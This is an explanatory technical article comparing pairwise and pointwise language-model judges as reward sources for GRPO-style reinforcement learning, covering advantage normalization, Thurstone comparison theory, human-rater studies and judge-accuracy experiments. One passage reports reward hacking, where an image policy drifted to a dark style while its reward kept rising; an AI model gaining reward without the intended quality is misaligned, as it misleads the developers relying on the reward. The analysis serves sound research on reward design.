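# Pairwise and pointwise language model judges as sources of reward in reinforcement learning

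## What the two kinds of judge return and how group-based training uses it

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it answer a prompt several times, giving each answer a number called the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each answer it produces during training a rollout. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by running unit tests on code or comparing the last line of a mathematics solution with an answer key. But much of what people want from language models, such as short stories, research reports and letters of condolence, is non-verifiable, meaning that no program can mark it right or wrong, so training on these tasks requires another source of reward.

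Human raters are too slow to judge all the answers that reinforcement learning generates. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) samples 8 rollouts for each of about 117,000 training prompts, which comes to more than 900,000 answers in a single pass over the data. A second language model therefore acts as judge. It can read one answer and return a score, or read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Many researchers prefer the comparison. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for instance, uses a pairwise judge on non-verifiable tasks on the grounds that such tasks benefit from relative judgments. Whether they do depends in good part on the algebra that training applies to the judge's output.

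### One prompt, three formats

In an invented example, the prompt asks for a two-sentence note to a colleague whose father has died. Answer A reads: "I was so sorry to hear about your dad. Forget Thursday's deadline, I'll cover it." Answer B reads: "Please accept my deepest condolences on the passing of your beloved father. May cherished memories bring you comfort at this difficult time."

A pointwise judge reads the prompt and answer A and returns a score, say 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. In a separate query, it reads the prompt and answer B, without A, and returns 7 again. Because the scores tie, they give training no information about which answer is better. Liu, Yu and colleagues, who used this 0-to-9 scale, got finer scores by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, a judge that gives probability 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8 yields a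 reward of 7.4.

A pairwise judge reads the prompt with both notes and returns a verdict such as "A is better", sometimes with a score for each. The verdict may depend on which note came first (position bias), so careful users run the judge again with the order reversed. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a pairwise judge prompt. The prompt instructs the judge to identify what the user's question requires, compare the two responses on those requirements, and avoid favouring an answer for its position or length. In this prompt, one of the two responses is always a high-quality reference answer.

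A listwise judge needs at least three answers. If we add a third note, C, that reads "Sorry for your loss, let me know if you need anything", one call to the judge might return the ranking A, C, B.

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for every rollout, and a pointwise judge provides one directly. A pairwise judge's verdicts or rankings must first be converted into numbers, for example by counting the comparisons each rollout wins.

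### How a judge learns and what it reads

It is easy to assume that a model trained on comparisons is a pairwise judge. Usually it is the opposite.

The older type, the discriminative reward model, is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for an answer where it would normally predict the next word. (The adjective refers to the architecture and does not promise that the model can tell close answers apart.) Developers commonly train it on pairs in which someone has marked one answer as preferred. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, is

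loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the model's score, and σ turns the lead of a over b into a probability that a is better. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, while a lead of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05, so training increases the lead. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so this training doesn't fix what a score of 4 means or make a 4 on one prompt worth the same as a 4 on another. Although it learns from comparisons, the trained model is a pointwise judge that reads one answer and returns one number.

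A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, often after some reasoning, and a program extracts the score or the preferred answer. It can be pairwise or pointwise, so the survey by Liu and colleagues classifies reward models on two separate axes. DeepSeek-GRM is generative and pointwise, and PairJudge RM is generative and pairwise. Skywork-Reward is pointwise, although its developers trained it by ranking on 26 million preference pairs. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) likewise uses only pairwise preferences in its reinforcement learning stage to train a generative judge that scores single answers against a written list of criteria (a rubric). *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) adds comparisons to a judge's training data but uses the judge only pointwise. The judge's classification score (macro-F1) rises by 2.5 points, to 90.4.

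A study that compares a discriminative scorer with a generative pairwise judge changes both the architecture and the format, so its result can't be credited to pairwise comparison alone. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the architecture from the effect of how the model is used. They trained one model of each type on the same preference data and the same 3-billion-parameter base. The generative model was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of its lead disappeared when the probability it gave to its preferred answer served as the reward. This result, which they call preliminary, suggests that a judge's skill at comparing answers can be lost when its judgment is converted into a number.

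### What GRPO does with the numbers

Much of the work on judges as reward uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of rollouts, collects a reward for each, and computes an advantage, the number that sets how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average instead:

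Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the rewards in the group. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero.

If a pointwise judge gives four rollouts the scores 8, 5, 5 and 4, the mean is 5.5 and the deviations are 2.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The squared deviations average 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5. Dividing each deviation by 1.5 gives advantages of 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. The table shows three changes to the same scores.

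| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 5, 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |
| 9, 6, 6, 5 (add 1) | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |
| 80, 50, 50, 40 (multiply by 10) | 55 | 15 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |
| 7.3, 7.0, 7.0, 6.9 (divide by 10, add 6.5) | 7.05 | 0.15 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |

Adding a constant to every score in a group raises the mean by the same amount, so the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying every score by a positive number scales the deviations and the standard deviation equally, so the multiplier cancels in the division. *ViRA* (2026) proves that the advantages stay the same even if the constant and multiplier differ between groups, which is the case that matters for judges. A judge can mark poems two points harder than emails, or use the whole scale for one and a small part of it for the other,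 without changing any advantage.

GRPO already compares rollouts with one another. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, rewrite the advantage so that it depends only on differences between pairs of rewards. For the first rollout above, the numerator is the average difference between its reward and that of each group member, including itself, which is (0 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. A pairwise judge makes the comparison itself, with both texts in view, whereas a pointwise judge scores each text before the rewards are subtracted. Vojnovic and Yun also show that for groups of two, normalization leaves only the sign of the difference, +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. In that case, a pointwise and a pairwise judge that agree on the order would train the policy identically.

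GRPO needs correct score differences within the group, so a correct order is not quite enough. Squaring the four scores preserves their order but changes the advantages to 1.70, −0.40, −0.40 and −0.89. An error that affects only one rollout's score does more damage, since it shifts that rollout's advantage and, through the mean, the advantages of the others. A judge also fails if it gives nearly every answer the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score with a test of whether a plan works when executed, and proves that a constant judge score adds no information about quality to the ranking within a group.

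In many implementations, the scale of the judge's scores cancels only approximately, because a small constant is added to the denominator to avoid division by nearly zero, as in the formula in *OR Else* (2026). Some variants drop the division. In those, a constant added to every score still cancels, but a judge that spreads its scores widely on one type of prompt gives that type more weight in training.

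### Small spreads and large advantages

The last row of the table shows a reason to drop the division by the standard deviation. Those scores span four tenths of a point, which may only be variation in the judge's scoring from one call to the next, yet the advantages are the same as when the best answer led by three points. *ViRA* gives a more extreme example. If eleven of twelve rollouts score the same and the twelfth scores lower by any amount, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32, whereas a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets −1.

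*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as the answer's true quality plus noise. The variance of the rewards is then roughly the variance of quality plus the variance of noise, and GRPO rescales this total to one regardless of how much of it is noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it accounts for 6% of the variance in the advantages when the true qualities in the group have a standard deviation of 2, and 86% when the rollouts are closer in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

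The same paper tests the remedy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Removing the division raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with a baseline's. Two variants that also reward diverse answers gained on AlpacaEval too, though one of them lost 0.9 points on a separate set of creative writing prompts. The change made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, where there is no noise to enlarge. This fits the model's prediction, and I put more weight on the contrast between the two settings than on the size of any one gain.

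The contrast between the two settings is better evidence here than the size of any one gain.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in training image generators. Pointwise reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images, GRPO's division by the spread of the scores magnified the small gaps, and the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without the quality that the reward was meant to measure. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares the images in pairs and rewards each one's share of wins, partly because these shares spread more widely between 0 and 1. A wider spread cannot solve the problem by itself, because GRPO divides by it, and a judge that chose at random in every pair would also produce well-spread win rates. Comparison can help only if the verdicts contain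 less error, relative to the true differences between images, than the scores do.

### Accuracy, repeatability and calibration

Arguments for pairwise judges often conflate several claims. Wang, Li and colleagues, for example, write that for images of similar quality, picking the better one is typically more reliable than assigning "well-calibrated absolute scores". But a judge can be reliable without being calibrated, and vice versa.

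Accuracy is how often a judge agrees with a trusted label, usually a human's choice between two answers. Pointwise judges can be tested this way too. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) has judges rate each answer from 1 to 5, then checks whether the higher-rated answer is the one the human chose. Repeatability is how often a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same material again, perhaps in a different order or layout. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly repeatable but may be very inaccurate.

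When a judge's scores are not repeatable, the errors carry over into the advantages. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a judge's inconsistency under changes of presentation as random error added to the true reward. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, an answer whose quality is one standard deviation above the mean of a group of eight gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time when the standard deviation of the errors equals that of quality, and about 70% of the time when it is twice as large.

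Calibration means different things for scores and verdicts. Scores are calibrated if a 7 represents the same quality on every prompt. A bare verdict cannot be calibrated in this sense, because "A is better" only ranks the two answers, and both may be bad. Verdicts are calibrated if the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. An accurate judge can still be poorly calibrated. Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe that when a generative judge reasons before its verdict, the probabilities of the possible verdicts often collapse, which makes them poor rewards even where the ranking is good.

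*RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses that require calibrated absolute judgments. By its algebra, however, GRPO with its usual normalization does not need scores to be calibrated across prompts. Better calibration of this kind would therefore add little in such training, whether the judge is pairwise or pointwise. It does matter when a developer sets a quality threshold or tracks whether a policy's answers are improving in absolute terms.

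The two kinds of judge may still differ in accuracy and repeatability on rollouts that one policy produced for one prompt, many of which are close in quality. The questions are whether the same judge recovers the true differences between these rollouts with less error by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time, and whether the gain improves the policy enough to justify the judge calls required.

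## Statistical theory of when comparing beats scoring

Statisticians and psychologists studied when comparing items works better than scoring them long before language models existed, with people as the judges. In their theory, the answer depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is and how much the items differ.

### Thurstone's model

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the standard model of comparison in 1927. Each item has a latent quality w, a number that nobody observes directly. A judge who compares items a and b perceives the difference w(a) − w(b) plus a random error, and reports only whether the result is positive or negative. If the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s₂ (the 2 is for two items in view), then

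P(a beats b) = Φ((w(a) − w(b)) / s₂),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An item that is better by one point wins 84% of the time if s₂ is 1, and 63% of the time if s₂ is 3. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure, with a logistic curve in place of Φ.

The matching model of scoring is simpler. The judge sees one item and returns w plus a random error with standard deviation s₁.

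Scores can carry more information than pairwise verdicts. A rating from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, while a verdict takes two and so carries at most one bit. Subtracting two scores also gives a verdict, but the scores can't be recovered from a verdict alone. These advantages seem to favor scoring, but the argument assumes that a verdict obtained by subtraction is as accurate as one the judge gives directly.

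### Experiments with human raters

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested that assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or to choose between two items. To compare the two formats, they converted the numbers into pairwise choices by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions. They measured error as the share of wrong choices, counting each tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating image search results, had no true answer, so for those they measured error as the rate at which workers disagreed with one another.

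*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the follow-up by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), revised several of the figures. The table gives the revised figures and the median time a worker took to finish the task.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
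| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all of them. The advantage is large for circles and piano notes, where a person can perceive the difference directly, and small or absent for spelling and taglines. Taglines are the closest of the seven to creative writing, and there scoring came out slightly ahead. (The 2014 version had comparison ahead on taglines too, by 29% to 31%.)

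The advantage of comparison in these results can't come from removing differences in how generous raters are, which its advocates often cite as its main benefit. The conversion subtracts two numbers from the same worker, so a constant generosity cancels. It also cancels in GRPO, so the advantage that remains in the table could still matter in training.

The revision's one large effect was to lower the scoring error for city distances from 46%, the most striking number in the 2014 version, to 20%. Both versions report the same results for an estimator that pools the answers of five workers. For distances, the ranking from pooled scores has a Kendall correlation with the truth of 0.085. This measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. Pooling five workers who each err on 20% of pairs should give far fewer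 errors. The pooled figure may well rest on the uncorrected data, so it deserves little weight.

The differences were smaller in the other two pooled tasks. For piano notes, comparison gave a lower squared error (0.44 against 0.51), though the uncertainty on each figure is about 0.05. For spelling, the two methods were about level, at 0.36 and 0.35. Comparison ordered the items better in both tasks, but GRPO uses the size of the differences between rewards, so squared error is the more relevant measure for training.

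### The minimax result

Fewer errors per judgment do not settle the matter, because each verdict also carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how well each format recovers the qualities of d items from the same total of n judgments. They used the minimax risk, which is the error of the best possible estimator in the worst case. For scoring, the squared error per item is

s₁² × d / n,

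which is the usual variance of an average of n/d scores. For comparison, with every pair judged equally often, Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error per item lies between

The two expressions are 0.0008 κ × s₂² × d / n and (5 / κ²) × s₂² × d / n, where κ = Φ(2B/s₂) × (1 − Φ(2B/s₂)).

B is the largest distance of any item's quality from the average. Both formats have the same factor d/n, so which is better depends only on s₁, s₂ and B, not on the number of items or judgments. Comparison is certain to be better if (5/κ²) s₂² is less than s₁², and scoring is certain to be better if 0.0008 κ s₂² is greater than s₁².

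The theorem gives almost no practical guidance. With s₂ = 1 and B = 1, κ is 0.022, so s₁ must exceed 100 before the theorem guarantees that comparison is better, and must be below 0.004 before it guarantees that scoring is better. Every realistic case lies between these two limits. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants.

### A sharper threshold

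Standard large-sample theory gives a usable threshold under the same two models. Suppose two items differ in quality by δ. A judge who reported the perceived difference as a number, with noise s₂, would supply 1/s₂² units of statistical information about δ. A judge who reports only the sign supplies a fraction of that:

fraction = φ(z)² / (Φ(z) × (1 − Φ(z))), with z = δ / s₂,

where φ is the normal bell curve. The fraction is 64% when the items are equal, 44% when they differ by one s₂, 13% at two and 1.5% at three. If a beats b every time, the verdicts cannot tell whether the gap is large or enormous. This is why the quality range appears in the theorem, and why Shah and colleagues find that the error grows without limit if B may be arbitrarily large.

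Rollouts that one policy writes for one prompt are often close in quality, which is the favourable case. Taking the 64% figure, n verdicts spread evenly over all pairs estimate the difference between two items with variance (π/2)(d − 1)s₂²/n. Scores do so with variance 2d s₁²/n. Comparison therefore wins when

s₂² < (4/π) × d/(d − 1) × s₁².

For example, take a group of eight rollouts, a budget of 56 judgments and a scoring noise of one point. The budget pays for seven scores per rollout, which leaves a typical error of 0.53 points in the estimated difference between two rollouts. It also pays for judging each of the 28 pairs twice. If the comparison noise is 1.0, the typical error is 0.44 and comparison wins. If it is 1.4, the error is 0.62 and scoring wins. The break-even point is s₂ = 1.21. (The formula is only approximate for so few judgments.)

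Subtracting two independent scores gives a difference with noise √2 × s₁, or about 1.41 points here. The journal version of the study, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, concludes from the error rates that people's comparison noise is typically below that level. But a judge with a comparison noise of 1.3 would be more accurate than subtracted scores on individual pairs and still less accurate than averaged scores on an equal number of judgments. Comparison noise has to be clearly below 1.41 for comparing to be the better method, so a small gain in pairwise accuracy may not be enough.

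The threshold also assumes that every judgment takes the same compute. If a comparison takes as much compute as two scores, because the judge reads two answers or the user asks in both orders, the break-even point for eight rollouts falls from 1.21 to 0.85. Comparing would then beat scoring only if a comparison were less noisy than a single score.

The error also depends on which pairs are compared. Shah and colleagues show that when every item is compared with one central item (an anchor), the error scales as it does in a full round-robin. A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, does much worse as the number of items grows. They conjecture exactly how the error depends on the pattern of pairs, and Lee and Courtade confirm one direction of the conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. If it holds, comparing eight items using one of them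 as the anchor gives about 1.75 times the squared error of a round-robin with the same number of comparisons.

### Where a language model judge may depart from the model

The theory assumes that the noise in each judgment is independent, but a language model that scores the same answer seven times may make the same mistake each time. Suppose the scoring noise has variance 1, and half of that variance comes from a fixed bias for or against the answer, such as one based on its length. Averaging seven scores then reduces the variance to 0.57, compared with 0.14 if the noise were independent. Comparisons have the same problem if the length bias affects every pair that includes the answer. A round-robin reduces only the errors specific to individual pairings, which partly average out across opponents.

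Thurstone's model also gives each answer a single overall quality value. Real answers have several qualities, and this can break transitivity. Suppose a judge compares three letters on three criteria and prefers whichever letter wins on at least two. From best to worst, the letters rank A, B, C on warmth; B, C, A on practical help; and C, A, B on brevity. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Although the judge has made no mistake on any criterion, giving each letter a single score cannot reproduce these verdicts. The same can happen when a judge stands in for many people, because a population's preferences can be intransitive even if each person's are transitive (*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, 2026).

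Finally, the model assumes that presentation order has no effect and that the noise is the same for every pair. The next section covers measurements of how far actual judges violate these assumptions.

### What a win rate rewards

In training, developers often use the win rate itself as the reward instead of using comparisons to estimate quality, and this changes what the policy learns to maximize. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, analyses a GRPO reward equal to a rollout's average pairwise score against the rest of its group.

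Under Thurstone's model, the expected win rate of an answer y against the policy's own answers y′ is

R(y) = average over y′ of Φ((w(y) − w(y′)) / s₂).

R rises with quality but stays between 0 and 1. If the quality of the policy's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and s₂ is also 1, an average answer has a win rate of 0.50. Answers one, two, three and four points above average have win rates of 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. The first point above average therefore adds 0.26 to the reward, while the fourth adds about 0.015.

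In a round-robin within one group, the win rates always average one half. Each comparison is worth one point, which goes to the winner or is split in a tie. A group of G rollouts plays G(G − 1)/2 comparisons and each rollout takes part in G − 1, so the average win rate is G(G − 1)/2 divided by G(G − 1). This holds regardless of the quality of the rollouts or the judge. The average reward therefore stays constant throughout training, and developers need a separate test to measure progress, such as comparison with a fixed set of answers.

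Although the average win rate can't rise, GRPO still makes the answers that beat the current policy more likely, because it treats each rollout's win rate as a fixed number when it computes the update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses such rewards as a game. In general, GRPO favours a high reward relative to the rest of the group, which can come from raising a rollout's own reward or lowering the others'. For win rates, the two are equivalent, because one rollout's win is another's loss. Before division by the standard deviation, a rollout's lead over the mean of the others is its own win rate minus one half, multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size.

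*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the objective in such self-play also changes with the policy, because a player's effective reward depends on its own policy. In the example above, the answer's win rate drops from 0.76 to 0.50 once the policy's average has risen by one point.

The policy with the highest win rate may not have the highest average quality. Suppose the opponent always writes answers of quality 0 and s₂ is 1. A policy that always writes answers of quality 1 wins 84% of the time. Another policy writes answers of quality 3 half the time and −0.5 otherwise. Its average quality is higher, at 1.25, but it wins only 65% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone, and that average reward matches a transformed win rate only if the Bradley-Terry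 model holds. On that view the first policy is better, though a user who generates ten poems and keeps the best one would want the second.

Because win rates are bounded, they limit the effect of an occasional wild score from the judge. In the earlier group with scores 8, 5, 5 and 4, the rollouts that scored 5 lead the one that scored 4 by 0.67 in advantage. If the judge mistakenly gives the first rollout 20 instead of 8, that lead shrinks to 0.15, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. If advantages are instead computed from expected win rates, with s₂ = 1, the lead is about 1.07 with or without the mistake.

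None of this matters much when all the rollouts are close in quality. Φ is almost a straight line near zero, so the expected win rate is then nearly linear in quality. After GRPO's normalization, the win rate gives almost the same advantages as perfect scores would.

### Cyclic preferences and self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied win-rate rewards without assuming that answers have a latent quality. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several behaviours from a policy, asks a judge to compare them, and rewards each by its share of wins. It requires only that preferences be antisymmetric, meaning that if a beats b 70% of the time, b beats a 30% of the time, and a behaviour compared with itself wins half the time.

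When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best answer, so the algorithm aims for a Minimax Winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy plays each move a third of the time. A Minimax Winner always exists, though it may have to randomize. If a reward function explains the preferences, the Minimax Winner is the best policy under that reward.

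One of the paper's proofs uses three options. Option a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. In a single round-robin, b has the highest win rate at 65%, compared with 50% for c and 35% for a. A Bradley-Terry reward model also ranks b highest, and a policy heavily optimized for that reward would nearly always choose b, which loses to a 70% of the time. The Minimax Winner chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each and c with probability 1/6, and it wins exactly half the time against every option.

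A win rate computed once and then frozen would thus make the same choice as the reward model. SPO instead recomputes the win rates against the current policy. As b becomes common, a wins more often, and as a becomes common, c does, and then b again. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy playing against itself in this way reaches an approximate Minimax Winner, so SPO doesn't need to train two opponents. But the basic guarantee covers the average of all the policies produced during training, and the last one may still be cycling among a, b and c. This is a limitation because developers usually release a single late checkpoint.

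In one experiment, preferences over the direction in which a simulated four-legged robot ended up were cyclic, and its final position moved in full circles over the course of training. In a smaller test with three options, SPO found the Minimax Winner almost exactly, while a policy trained on a continually updated reward model typically settled on one option.

On control tasks with a true reward, SPO matched or improved on the reward model. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preferences at random, SPO kept up on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. They attribute the worse results to the reward model's ability to average out noise over many comparisons. A raw win rate averages over only the comparisons made for a single rollout.

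The SPO experiments did not include language models. In the control tasks, SPO could compare each new behaviour with a stored queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones, but answers to different prompts are not comparable, so a language model must produce several answers to every prompt. It is also not obvious that a policy should preserve a preference cycle. A mixture of answers serves users better than a single favourite if the cycle reflects real disagreement among them, but it only preserves the judge's errors if those caused the cycle. SPO cannot distinguish the two cases.

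## Tests of the same judge scoring and comparing

In theory, the better format depends on two noise levels that differ between judges, so only experiments can show which format a given language model handles better. The most informative experiments have one model judge the same answers in both formats, so that only the format changes.

### Accuracy on the same material

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) ran such a test on LunarLander, a simulation in which a program learns to land a spacecraft on a pad. The judges read text descriptions of single attempts from a given moment onwards, covering engine use, snapshots of position and speed, and the outcome. Yu collected 2,046 descriptions at 279 moments, about seven per moment, which form 6,792 pairs within each moment's set. The attempts at each moment started from the same state, so they resemble the rollouts in a GRPO group.

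Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the descriptions in three ways under the same instructions. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions from one moment with ties allowed, or compared two and answered A, B or SAME. Yu ran the rankings and comparisons in two presentation orders, took the correct answer for each pair from the simulator's reward, and counted a tie as half right. He settled on the analysis before running the test. The table gives the share of pairs each format ordered correctly, with 95% intervals for the differences, in percentage points.

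| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing | Pairs with tied scores | Ranking minus scoring | Comparing minus scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% | 7.2 (5.5 to 9.0) | 8.2 (5.3 to 11.2) |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% | 10.5 (8.5 to 12.5) | 9.9 (6.2 to 13.6) |

(Direct comparison covered only 823 pairs. The last column presumably uses those pairs alone, which would explain why it doesn't match the other columns exactly.)

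Both relative formats beat scoring for both judges, and none of the intervals for these differences comes near zero. The stronger judge was 1.4 points better at ranking (0.3 to 2.5) but 1.8 points worse at scoring (0.2 to 3.3), although Yu had predicted that a stronger judge would narrow the gap. This happened because Flash's scores clustered near the ends of the scale. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so almost half of all descriptions got one of just two of the eleven possible scores, and half the pairs tied. When Flash ranked the same descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

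### How ties change the gap

Counting a tie as half right gives the result one would expect from breaking it with a coin toss. If a share t of pairs tie and the judge orders a share a of the others correctly, the reported accuracy is

t/2 + (1 − t) × a.

For Flash's scores, 0.553 = 0.25 + 0.5a, so a is about 61%. Counting ties in other ways gives very different gaps from the same Flash judgments.

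| Treatment of ties | Scoring | Ranking | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half right | 55.3% | 65.7% | 10.5 |
| Left out | 60.6% | 66.1% | 5.5 |
| Wrong | 30.3% | 64.3% | 34.0 |

About half of the reported gap therefore comes from ties, and the rest from pairs the judge scored in the wrong order. For Flash-Lite, the weaker judge, leaving out tied scores raises scoring accuracy to about 63%, less than a percentage point below the reported accuracy of its rankings. Ties may therefore explain most of its gap, unless its rankings also tied often. But leaving out ties probably overstates the accuracy of scoring, because the pairs a judge gives different scores are likely to be easier.

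Giving ties half credit suits training best, because a tie gives the policy no signal, correct or incorrect, about that pair. Flash's scores ordered 30% of pairs correctly and 20% incorrectly, a net lead of about 11 points. Its rankings ordered 64% correctly and 33% incorrectly, a net lead of about 31 points, so they provided nearly three times as much net signal per pair.

However, pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores, which GRPO uses. Suppose a judge gives three landings a 9 and one crash a 0. The advantages are 0.58 for each landing and −1.73 for the crash. These scores don't separate the landings from each other, only from the crash, which is the easiest distinction to get right. Both judges were essentially perfect at telling a crash from a safe outcome when they ranked. Coarse scores may therefore train a policy better than their pairwise accuracy suggests,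 at least while the policy still crashes often.

The test also measures accuracy per judgment rather than per call. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, a round-robin in both orders takes as many calls as scoring each answer seven times. Averaging those seven scores would break some of the ties. Finer scales would break others, as the next section explains.

Comparing also had the smallest advantage on nearly equal pairs, where its advocates most need it. Every format was close to chance on these pairs, while comparing and ranking were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring on clearly different ones. In a related experiment on the same simulator, Flash-Lite ranked clearly different crashes correctly 74% of the time. Adding speed and leg contact to the descriptions raised this to 78% but left accuracy on nearly equal crashes at 53%.

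Absolute accuracy was low partly because the simulator's reward doesn't match the goal described to the judges. When one lander came to rest and the other ran out of time, the judges agreed with the reward only 62% to 66% of the time. But in 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, so the judges' choices on those pairs look reasonable. The results are strong evidence about these two judges on this task, but weaker evidence about judging stories or research reports, because the descriptions are mostly physical measurements.

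### Predicting what a model can do

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares the two formats on a different problem, predicting how well a model will do on hard tasks from the way it solves easy ones. The judges read only transcripts with correct final answers, so they could not rely on correctness. The researchers used seven or eight earlier models of known capability to convert the judgments into predictions for 16 newer models across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

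Pairwise judging gave a mean squared error of 0.26 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34), compared with 1.01 (0.67 to 1.35) for absolute scores of single transcripts. The typical misses were about 0.5 and 1.0 on the capability scale. Simple features such as transcript length, used without a judge, gave an error of 0.86. Only pairwise judging did significantly better than assigning every new model the average capability of the earlier ones.

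This gap is far larger than the one Yu found, even though every transcript ended in a correct answer. But the prediction for each model combines evidence from many transcripts, which can turn a modest advantage per comparison into a large one overall. Transcripts from different models may also differ more from each other than rollouts from one policy do.

The result also varied over time. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging failed to beat the simple average in four of ten half-year periods. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. A pairwise judge in training could fail similarly if the policy develops a style of answer unlike any the judge has learned to assess.

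Pairwise judging relied heavily on the models' reasoning. When the researchers removed that reasoning from the transcripts, its error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. A judge that reads only final answers may therefore gain less from comparing them.

The general finding is older than either study. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie and colleagues, 2024), among others, with showing that comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments. The newer tests add an estimate of the gap for recent judges and, in Yu's case, a reason for much of it.

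### Repeated scores and repeated verdicts

Repeatability is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, measured it for pointwise scores. They train agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, and they argue that as a policy improves, its rollouts receive nearly the same score, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The judge's noise then hides the real differences, a problem they call discriminative collapse. To illustrate it, they took the rollouts for one query during training, scored each once, and then scored them all again over several independent rounds. The variation in each rollout's score across rounds was comparable to the variation between rollouts.

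The observed spread between single scores includes the noise, so if the noise has a standard deviation 80% as large as that spread, it accounts for 64% of the variance. If the two are equal, noise accounts for all of the variance and the scores carry no information about quality.

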